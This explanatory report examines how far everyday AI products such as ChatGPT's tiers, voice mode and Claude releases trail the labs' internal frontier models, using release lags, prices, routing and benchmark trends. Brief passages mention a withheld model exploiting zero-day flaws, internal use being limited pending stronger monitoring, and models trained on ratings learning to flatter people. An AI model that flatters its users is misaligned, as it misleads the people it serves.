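# Do everyday AI products reveal or hide how far the research frontier has moved?

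## What is the research frontier, and what can a product show of it?

Most people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) through products such as chatbots, voice assistants and the summaries at the top of search pages. The companies behind these products also have stronger systems, which they sell to some customers, share with a few outside organisations or keep for their own staff. People's first-hand knowledge of AI therefore depends on which system they use. In April 2026, two OpenAI products differed greatly in ability. Videos on social media showed the free voice mode of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, struggling with simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash. The most expensive version of Codex, its coding tool, could work alone for an hour and restructure an entire program. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the two in a post quoted in The Decoder's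 *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

One cause of the contrast was that the voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, with knowledge that stopped in April 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that few users knew this, since it feels as if "the AI that you can talk to should be the smartest AI". OpenAI has since replaced that model. Its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), dated July 8, describes a stronger voice model that passes difficult questions to a text model in the background. So the contrast belongs to the spring of 2026, but it arose because one company ran several systems of very different strength, and that is still normal.

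In this report, the research frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. An everyday product is an AI system that ordinary people can use without special access. Other writers use "frontier" a little differently. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, apply "frontier AI" to particularly capable general-purpose AI. Companies tend to use the word for the best model they sell. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model". That places Astra at the top of OpenAI's catalogue, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was running a stronger system internally at the time.

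"Most capable" is also hard to define, because ability is uneven. Bengio and colleagues call it "jagged" because the same system can do very well on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. Over the same year, the frontier may have moved a long way in mathematics but barely at all in giving advice.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Training produces its weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A product wraps one or more models in other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, for instance by running code or browsing the web. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. One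 example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By late 2025 the leading models answered more than 80 percent of them correctly. In OpenAI's own tests, the voice mode shown in those videos scored 45.3 percent.

### From the laboratory to the phone

A new capability usually appears first as a laboratory result. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. OpenAI announced the score but had not released the model, so outsiders could not try it on problems of their own.

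The next stage is internal deployment, a company's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The broader sense is more convenient here because a company keeps using a model internally after it starts selling it. At this stage employees can see what the system does and almost nobody else can. The internal version may also have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers later get. Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to spend more and more time in internal use. They argued that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a system that can do some of it helps the leading company pull further ahead, and selling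 that system to rivals gives away part of the advantage. They thought it likely that some systems would never be released. These were forecasts, and they acknowledged how little outsiders knew about internal use.

In a limited release, a company gives a model only to chosen outside organisations. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes two cases from mid-2026. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol with trusted partners before its wider rollout, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was still restricting its Mythos model to a small number of organisations. Staff at those organisations could judge the models from experience, while everyone else had to rely on what those staff and the AI companies chose to publish.

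General release makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, but not everyone gets the same model, because most AI products come in tiers that range from free to very expensive. In October 2026, for example, ChatGPT users on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Subscribers to the more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol, and those on Pro could also choose a setting that used GPT-6 Astra. The top subscription cost $500 a month and included a faster version of Astra for long pieces of work. Few people are near that level. Axios put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 50 million, out of more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in eighteen.

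Most users form their impression of AI from the free default, but model names don't make clear what they are getting. OpenAI began rolling out "GPT-6" to paying users on October 7 and to free users on October 8. Free users got Luna, so the one-day gap may understate how far behind they were. The Decoder had summed up an earlier switch, to GPT-5.6 Luna in August, as more chats with a weaker model.

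Last, a capability can end up inside something that people do not think of as an AI product. This stage reaches the most people, and they know the least about what they are seeing. When Apple released iOS 26 for the iPhone in autumn 2025, ChatGPT requests made through Siri and Apple's writing tools switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to 9to5Mac. Someone who asked Siri the same question before and after the update could therefore get answers from two generations of model. Many people also use AI in search summaries and customer-service bots without knowing it.

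Capabilities do not always take these steps in order. Anthropic's Fable model was already public when US export controls took it offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026. In May 2026, outside developers could build on a voice model with what OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) calls "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", two months before ChatGPT's own voice mode improved. GPT-6.2 arrived on November 17 in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer projects. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported a version for ordinary chat a week later.

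### One model, several products

Even a user who knows the model's name does not know quite what they are getting, because much depends on how long the product lets the model reason. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on hard problems more steps generally give better answers. The steps take time and computing power, which somebody has to pay for. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI charges developers $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 from the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. At the Astra price, a reply of 1,000 tokens costs four cents, while an agent that writes half a million tokens of reasoning and code costs $20, before counting anything it reads. A company can sell that much work to a software firm, but it can hardly give it away to hundreds of millions of people with everyday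 questions.

A model's tools also affect what it can do. In a plain chat window, a model can suggest a correction to a program but can't test it. The same model inside a coding agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. Companies also add instructions that users don't normally see, which tell the model how long its answers should be or what to avoid.

In March and April 2026 Anthropic in effect ran an unplanned experiment on how a product affects what users see of a model. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, complained for six weeks that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, which LeadDev describes in detail. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the tool look frozen. On March 26 a bug began discarding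 the model's earlier reasoning mid-session, which made it seem forgetful. In April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), neither the model's weights nor the service through which outside developers call it directly changed during this period.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the model itself was not at fault. Still, it admitted that lowering the effort was a mistake, and three separate faults that reached different users at different times would explain why their complaints differed. Claude Code users could raise the effort by hand, but Fortune (2026) reported that people who paid for the Pro versions of Anthropic's desktop app and of Cowork, its agent for office work, could not. During those weeks, a paying customer could use Anthropic's best public model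 and come away with a wrong idea of what it could do.

Two products sometimes offer different versions of a model under the same name. In August 2026 OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and put that version only in ChatGPT's chat tab. Codex kept the earlier one, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. A programmer using Codex and a casual user of ChatGPT could therefore both say they had tried GPT-5.6 Sol, even though they had used different versions.

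### What products hide and what they test

The simplest way for a product to mislead is to run an older or weaker model than its user thinks. ChatGPT's voice mode did this until July 2026, so users mistook a system from 2024 for the state of AI in 2026.

People can also use a product that runs a strong model for tasks that don't test what has improved. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information, according to Axios. An example in OpenAI's announcement of the retuned Sol illustrates how little such questions can show. A person in San Francisco wants to cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The old model answered that the rider would probably stay dry and should bring a light windbreaker, and the new one answered that the rider would stay dry and should bring a light wind layer. The new answer is shorter and mentions the wind sooner,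 which is a real improvement for someone about to leave the house, but it doesn't show how much better the newest models had become at programming. Karpathy made the related point that most people who pay for the best models never attempt the technical work where the largest recent gains were made.

Marketing can also mislead people about the frontier. The GPT-Live announcement promises that voice users can draw on "our latest frontier models". According to a footnote, the free version calls GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast variant, while paying users can choose one that runs for longer before answering. Anyone who believes the announcement will overrate the free product, and users disappointed by the free product may conclude that the frontier is no better.

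Products are often poor evidence of what the best system can do at its best, but they may be better evidence of whether AI is useful than anything a laboratory produces. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems tend to do better in tests before release than in practice. Some benchmarks are out of date, and some have leaked into the training data, so the model has in effect seen the questions. Many cover a narrow range of tasks, and few include the unfamiliar interfaces and odd problems of an ordinary working day.

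Long tasks also require reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds at something it is able to do. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a twenty-step job only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 82 percent of the time. These two agents would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, but anyone who gave them a day's work would easily notice the difference.

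Something similar may have happened with GPT-6.2. OpenAI presented it as "a new standard for professional work", and its benchmark results were impressive. But Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers ran into unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the model ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but agreed that the experience could be better. A handful of early reviews is weak evidence about a model, but it is evidence that a benchmark score leaves out. A product with a billion weekly users will keep producing such evidence, in situations that no test designer thought of.

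People who argue about AI progress often shift between three questions. The first is how far products trail the frontier, in months and in ability, and why. Dates, prices and test scores provide much of the answer. The second is what people have inferred from the products they see. This is a matter of history and psychology, and the answer need not follow the size of the lag, since a user can misjudge a product that is fully up to date. The third is about rules. Laws that take effect when a company releases a system rest on the assumption that the system starts to matter to outsiders only then, but the company's own staff may already have been working with it for months.

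## How far behind the labs' best systems are public products?

A release lag is the time from when a company's staff first use a model to when anyone can sign up or pay for it. Companies advertise the release date but seldom publish the date of first internal use, so most known lags start from a later event, such as an announcement, or a less precise one, such as the end of training.

### Lags with dates

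On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on November 5, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller ones. The public waited 264 days from the announcement for the full model, but the true lag was longer, since OpenAI's researchers must have been running it for some time beforehand.

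OpenAI finished training GPT-4's base model in August 2022, according to the model's system card (a document in which a company describes a model's abilities and safety tests). It kept GPT-4 secret at first, then released it to paying ChatGPT users on March 14, 2023, about seven months after training ended. ChatGPT itself came out during that period on a weaker model, so the people it amazed in December 2022 were using a system that OpenAI had already surpassed.

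In a late January 2025 essay on export controls and the Chinese company DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned in passing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released the model on June 20, 2024, so the lag was roughly two to five months. This estimate depends on Amodei's remark, and he did not say whether the nine to twelve months covered all of the training.

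According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it 117 days later, on April 16, 2025.

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. On April 7, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to a small group of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against a general release because attackers could use the same abilities, though it said its safety policy had not required this decision.

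Nine weeks later the public got a similar but new model, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the security partners received on the same day. In its launch post, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The 105 days from February 24 to June 9 are therefore how long the public waited for a model about as strong as Mythos Preview, not the release lag of any single model.

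In some fields, the public still lacked access to the best capabilities. Fable 5's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, sent most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6 percent, so Fable's users were still far behind Anthropic's partners in that field. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, an export order issued three days after the launch took Fable 5 offline. Until it returned, Opus 4.8 was again the best Claude model on general sale.

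### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

A count of days doesn't measure how much stronger the withheld model was. Analysts have tried to express this as "months ahead of trend". They draw a trend line through earlier models' scores and count how many months sooner the new model reached its score than the trend would have. For Mythos Preview, their estimates range from less than one month to about seven.

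Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The method assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that a model's expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply it rises on that benchmark. Fitting these values to all the known results lets analysts compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own best models over time, one before a chosen bend and one after. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic put the bend.

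At the top of that range, Anthropic's progress between Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5) and Mythos Preview (April 7) ran at 4.3 times the old pace. That is more than eight months of progress in two, which puts Mythos Preview between six and seven months ahead of trend. But this slope is based on little more than two models, so a single unusual one can make it very steep. The ratio of 1.86 comes from putting the bend at Opus 4.5, in November 2025. That gives about eight months of progress in four and a half, a lead of just under four months. Anthropic said the uncertainty was large, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model properly and a different reasonable selection could have changed the result.

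The next publicly available Claude model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, and Anthropic placed it back on the old trend line. Someone who followed only public models would have seen no jump.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked only at security skills, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index of the same kind. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the linear trend that models had followed since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale on April 23, was about three months ahead.

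Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations ran 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

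*How good is Mythos?*, published about a month after the announcement, argues that the model is close to trend. For each cyber benchmark with enough history, it fits a trend to the best scores before Mythos, resamples the data many times to estimate the trend's uncertainty, and pools the results by taking the median. Mythos Preview is 0.75 months ahead of trend by this estimate, and 2.6 months ahead at the optimistic end. GPT-5.5 does slightly better. For general ability, the essay reconstructs the public version of the index from Anthropic's published scores and finds a lead of one to two months.

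Much of the disagreement about cyber skills arises because testers had different versions of Mythos. Some early evaluations used a snapshot from partway through development, which Epoch AI found was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. When *How good is Mythos?* appeared, no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The April version later did so in three out of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* treats Mythos Preview's narrow lead over GPT-5.5 on the CyberGym benchmark as its strongest evidence against a big jump, but Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to separate strong models. Epoch AI had later data and harder tests, so its estimate of exploit-writing ability is the better one.

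For general ability, the low estimate is more convincing. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with other Claude models. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month later, scored 157.7, so part of Anthropic's jump may have been catching up with OpenAI.

All these estimates use the release date for most other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which makes its lead look larger. Ordinary customers got a model of similar general ability on June 9, two months after the announcement. If the estimates used that date instead, a lead of one or two months would disappear.

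### The usual lag

People who follow the industry have estimated the typical lag at anywhere from a few weeks to six months. Companies often let a few customers try a model only weeks before everyone else, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, which supports the shorter estimates. GPT-4 supports the longer ones, as does the experimental OpenAI model that earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. The olympiad model's developers said at the time that they would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

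These cases are thin evidence, because they became known through something unusual and the lag is measured from a different event in each. For example, GPT-4's base training ended in August 2022, but making the model usable took months more, so staff did not have the finished product then. Models also change week by week inside a company, and it may be impossible to say on which day employees first used a given one. Insiders aren't neutral either, since hinting at a much stronger internal model helps a company recruit and raise money, while pressure from regulators gives it reason to play the model down. The three most recent cases here, counting Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as one, would all fit a lag of three to four months, but three cases are too few to establish an average.

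The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is better measured. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

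This figure compares models that are already on the market, so it doesn't measure how far the public is from the frontier, though it is sometimes mistaken for that. A model that a company never lets outsiders test has no public score to include. This lag also has a different cause from the release lag, the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Moonshot was behind Google because it had not yet managed to build a model as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and it would have been behind even if every company released its models on the day it finished them. The two lags add up, so if the release lag is three months, someone who runs the best open-weight model is about seven months behind the frontier.

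### From months to ability

A three-month lag can be a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. The most convenient measure of that improvement is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

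If the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every D months, a lab's best system can manage tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a public product that lags it by L months can.

| Release lag | Doubling every 7 months (March 2025) | Doubling every 3.6 months (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Suppose the best public model can do ten-hour tasks half the time. At the older pace, a model three months ahead could do tasks of thirteen and a half hours equally reliably, a difference a user might not notice. At the newer pace, that would be almost eighteen hours, and for a model six months ahead, about thirty-two. To keep the capability gap the same as in early 2025, a company with a three-month lag would have had to cut that lag to about a month and a half.

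The formula assumes that the unreleased model is on the same trend as the public ones. A model like Mythos Preview may be above that trend, at least in some skills, and METR's finding of faster progress inside Anthropic also suggests the gap there could be larger. But a time horizon is a poor measure of ability at work that is hard to score, so a model that can handle programming tasks 1.8 times as long is not 1.8 times as useful to someone who wants advice about a lease.

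### Early December 2026

By the end of 2026, the public could see some results from AI models it could not use. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 24, gives two examples. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

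Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described internal models "far more powerful" than anything on sale, and said many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees thought the best models should never leave the companies, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and people who are worried about safety are probably more likely to talk to a reporter about it. Nobody outside the companies can check the claim that the models are "far more powerful". Mathematicians can read the proofs, but these only show a lead in mathematics. They don't show how much better the same models would be at planning a holiday or running a small business.

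OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither company denied that safety was slowing releases.

Six days later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models," as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause was to last until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had already delayed some launches.

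The same essay contained several other delays, which press coverage conflated. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the pause on general release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, was mostly about the separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. A pause on general release widens the release lag, because the public product stays the same while the internal model remains in use. A delay in training slows the frontier itself and gives everyday products a little time to catch up. Some of the delays affected staff as well as customers. Anthropic had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it planned to wait two weeks before using new models to build their successors.

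### Will the gap grow?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between the labs' best systems and public products to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) notes that when progress is faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in ability, as the arithmetic above shows. Patel argues that the lag will also get longer, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that an AI company does not need for its own research. The company has to build classifiers and interfaces, settle security with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model in skills such as making slides. If AI is by then doing much of the research that produces better AI, a company that spends time on this work will lose ground to its competitors.

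Public opinion could also discourage companies from releasing models. Patel suggests that once each new model threatens another group of jobs, a company may prefer to improve its systems out of sight rather than provoke the government with another release. A company also has less to gain from a release if it believes it is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, because it would expect to earn more by getting there first than by selling more use of its current models. Patel proposes a rule that would make companies release a model before using it to build the next one.

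This argument about incentives depends on the leading company caring much more about the race than about present income. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits only partly. It held Mythos Preview back, but its handling of Fable 5 suggests that it also cared about sales. It released Fable 5 within nine weeks, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and said in its launch post that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it safely could. It also included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks without knowing whether it had enough computing power to keep it there.

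Competition is the main reason the lag might shrink. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two were nearly tied on several of the benchmarks then available. Customers who could not get Mythos could buy GPT-5.5 instead. Open-weight models add to the pressure to release, because a company that releases nothing new for four months can expect a model close to its best product to be available for download. Sales also help pay for the computing power needed to compete.

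The employees in the Axios report fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which would mean releasing models too early. Patel expects companies to keep their best models internal out of self-interest. Both could be right about different models, since a company can sell a version with strict safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and keep the strongest one for its own research.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the company announced its delays on November 30, less than two weeks after they began trading. Investors may have approved of the caution, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a code-breaking breakthrough, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

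## Why do everyday products lag?

Fear of misuse and pressure from competitors affect when a company releases its strongest model. Even after its release, most people use products that run an older or cheaper model, or that leave out part of what the strongest one can do. Some causes of this lag can disappear within months, while others take years to overcome.

### Cost and speed

In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $50 per million tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra, $10 from GPT-6 Sol and 50 cents from GPT-6 Luna. Larger models generally do more arithmetic for each token, so they need more time on expensive hardware. Suppose a billion people, about as many as use ChatGPT each week, each ask ten questions a week and get 500-token replies. At these prices, a year of replies would cost about $130 million from Luna and $13 billion from Astra. If Astra also wrote 4,500 tokens of reasoning before each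 reply, the bill would be $130 billion. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but even a tenth of that would be a huge amount to spend on a free product.

Prices fall quickly, though. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna's output price from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens, according to a table in the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*. OpenAI attributed its price cuts to better ways of building and running its models. A week after the cut, it announced that Luna would become the default for free users, with unlimited text chats. The timing suggests that running costs largely determined which model OpenAI chose for free users. As recently as June, free users could send only ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a weaker model, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026).

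Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the same piece that OpenAI first introduced subscriptions to ration computing power, and that the revenue was a side effect. Bank of America's customer data suggest that only about 3 percent of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, not counting people whose employer or university paid.

A much cheaper model isn't always much worse. In August OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail. Luna gave answers with at least one factual error 62 percent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol did so 68 percent less often, although developers were paying 25 times as much for Sol's output as for Luna's. This was OpenAI's own test, but it suggests that free users lose little when they ask for facts. They lose more on long or difficult work, which is also where extra reasoning helps most.

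Speed also matters, since someone who asks how long to boil an egg does not want to wait a minute for the answer. OpenAI has tried to make the wait less noticeable. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still reasoning and add to the answer later.

### Routing and the people who reach the best models

A company can reduce the cost and the wait by giving each question only as much reasoning as it needs. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it built ChatGPT around a router, a program that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons for longer. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that developers had already been combining models this way since about 2018.

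A router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has answered it. Sending too many questions to the fast model gives users poor answers to hard ones, which may lead them to blame the whole system, while sending too few makes the company pay for unnecessary reasoning. OpenAI's router failed for part of GPT-5's launch day, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to adjust when the router switched models.

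Until then, users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu, and very few did. According to Altman's figures, which Willison (2025) quoted on August 10, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20 plan, it rose from 7 percent to 24 percent. These numbers come from the first days after a heavily publicised launch, when people may have been trying harder questions than usual. Even so, most users in both groups still did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

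OpenAI later dropped automatic switching for most individual users. Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan lost it on December 11, 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, and Plus and Pro subscribers lost it on September 14, 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes. Since August 2026, free users have had a "Think" button for hard questions, which gives Luna more time but does not switch to a stronger model. Judging by the figures from before the router, many people will probably never press it.

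Even careful users may struggle to find out which model they have. In late October 2026, the release notes listed GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, while OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.6 Luna. According to the help page, when subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 with a medium amount of reasoning.

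More recent figures on reasoning model use cover only businesses. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar examined customers of the company's two business plans. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). These models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. Employers pay for these accounts and many of the users have technical jobs, so the growth may not extend to people with free accounts at home.

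### Uneven improvement

Even with access to the best models, some people would not see how far AI has advanced. In his April 2026 post, Karpathy described two reasons why people disagreed about AI's progress. Many had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and were still judging AI by its mistakes. Others paid $200 a month for the best models but used them for search, writing and advice, where the gains were smaller. The people most impressed by AI both paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

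Karpathy explained the uneven gains partly by how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A computer can score a program by running it against a set of tests, so a company can repeat the process millions of times without a person judging each attempt. A condolence letter is much harder to score because people disagree about what makes a good one, and a model that learns from their ratings may learn to flatter them instead of writing better letters. Karpathy also said that businesses pay more for technical work, so AI companies assign more of their staff to improving it.

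OpenAI's release schedule fits the commercial explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in Codex and ChatGPT Work on September 22, 2026, but did not bring it to ordinary chat until October 7. By then, OpenAI had begun replacing it in Codex and Work with GPT-6.1 Sol.

A typical ChatGPT user rarely asks for help with coding, the kind of work at which AI has improved most. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported OpenAI data in which practical advice made up 28.1 percent of requests and coding help only 4.6 percent. Coding's share had fallen, perhaps because programmers had moved to agents such as Codex.

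Mokski and Sarkar's study is a weak test of whether people notice when AI gets better at work in their own field. They used GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks, to measure how much GPT-5.6 had improved at the work of 19 kinds of department. Departments with larger gains tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, but the correlation was only 0.34, which would explain about 12 percent of the variation (0.34²). With 19 departments, a correlation of this size could easily be chance.

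Karpathy is an informed programmer describing what he has observed, and he didn't measure how many people fall into each group. His account also understates progress in everyday use, if OpenAI's test of factual errors is a fair guide. But a user has to check an answer to notice that it contains fewer mistakes, whereas a programmer can see at once that an agent has finished a job that used to take days.

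### The voice assistant that stayed in 2024

ChatGPT's old voice mode, the product in the videos Karpathy mentioned, fell behind partly because of its design. OpenAI's first voice system chained three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Conversations were slow, and information such as tone of voice could get lost between the models. But an ordinary text model wrote the reply, so in principle OpenAI could replace that model whenever it had a better one.

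Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that took in sound and produced sound. It responded faster, but OpenAI could no longer make its answers smarter just by plugging in a newer text model. Voice therefore stayed on GPT-4o for subscribers and GPT-4o mini for free users while text chat was already using GPT-5.1, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* explained. By July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT, including those who only used dictation.

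GPT-Live, which replaced the old model that month, separates conversation from reasoning again. One model listens and speaks at the same time, deciding many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and keeps the conversation going while a text model works on the harder questions. OpenAI can now upgrade the text model separately. In April the voice mode had been about two years behind, but on September 9 OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available for hard questions in ChatGPT Voice on some plans, six days after first giving it to a limited set of organisations.

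Design explains only part of the delay. Outside developers got the stronger voice model in May, so the technology existed by then. Some of the remaining time went into refining the product. Willison (2026), who had early access to GPT-Live for a few weeks, found that it interrupted him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes, including a question about where owls go before dusk. He reported the problem, which a benchmark of scientific knowledge would not have revealed, and OpenAI seems to have made it less common.

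GPT-Live also launched without video or screen sharing, so anyone who wanted those features still had to use the old voice mode. Business, enterprise and education accounts did not get GPT-Live.

### Reliability

A laboratory can show that something is possible with a system that fails too often to be a useful product. Mythos Preview set a record by breaking through the harder of the UK AI Security Institute's two simulated networks in three out of ten attempts, but an assistant that booked the right flight at that rate would be useless.

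Small errors add up, so longer tasks need each step to be more reliable. The figures below assume that an agent cannot fix its mistakes and that each step succeeds or fails independently.

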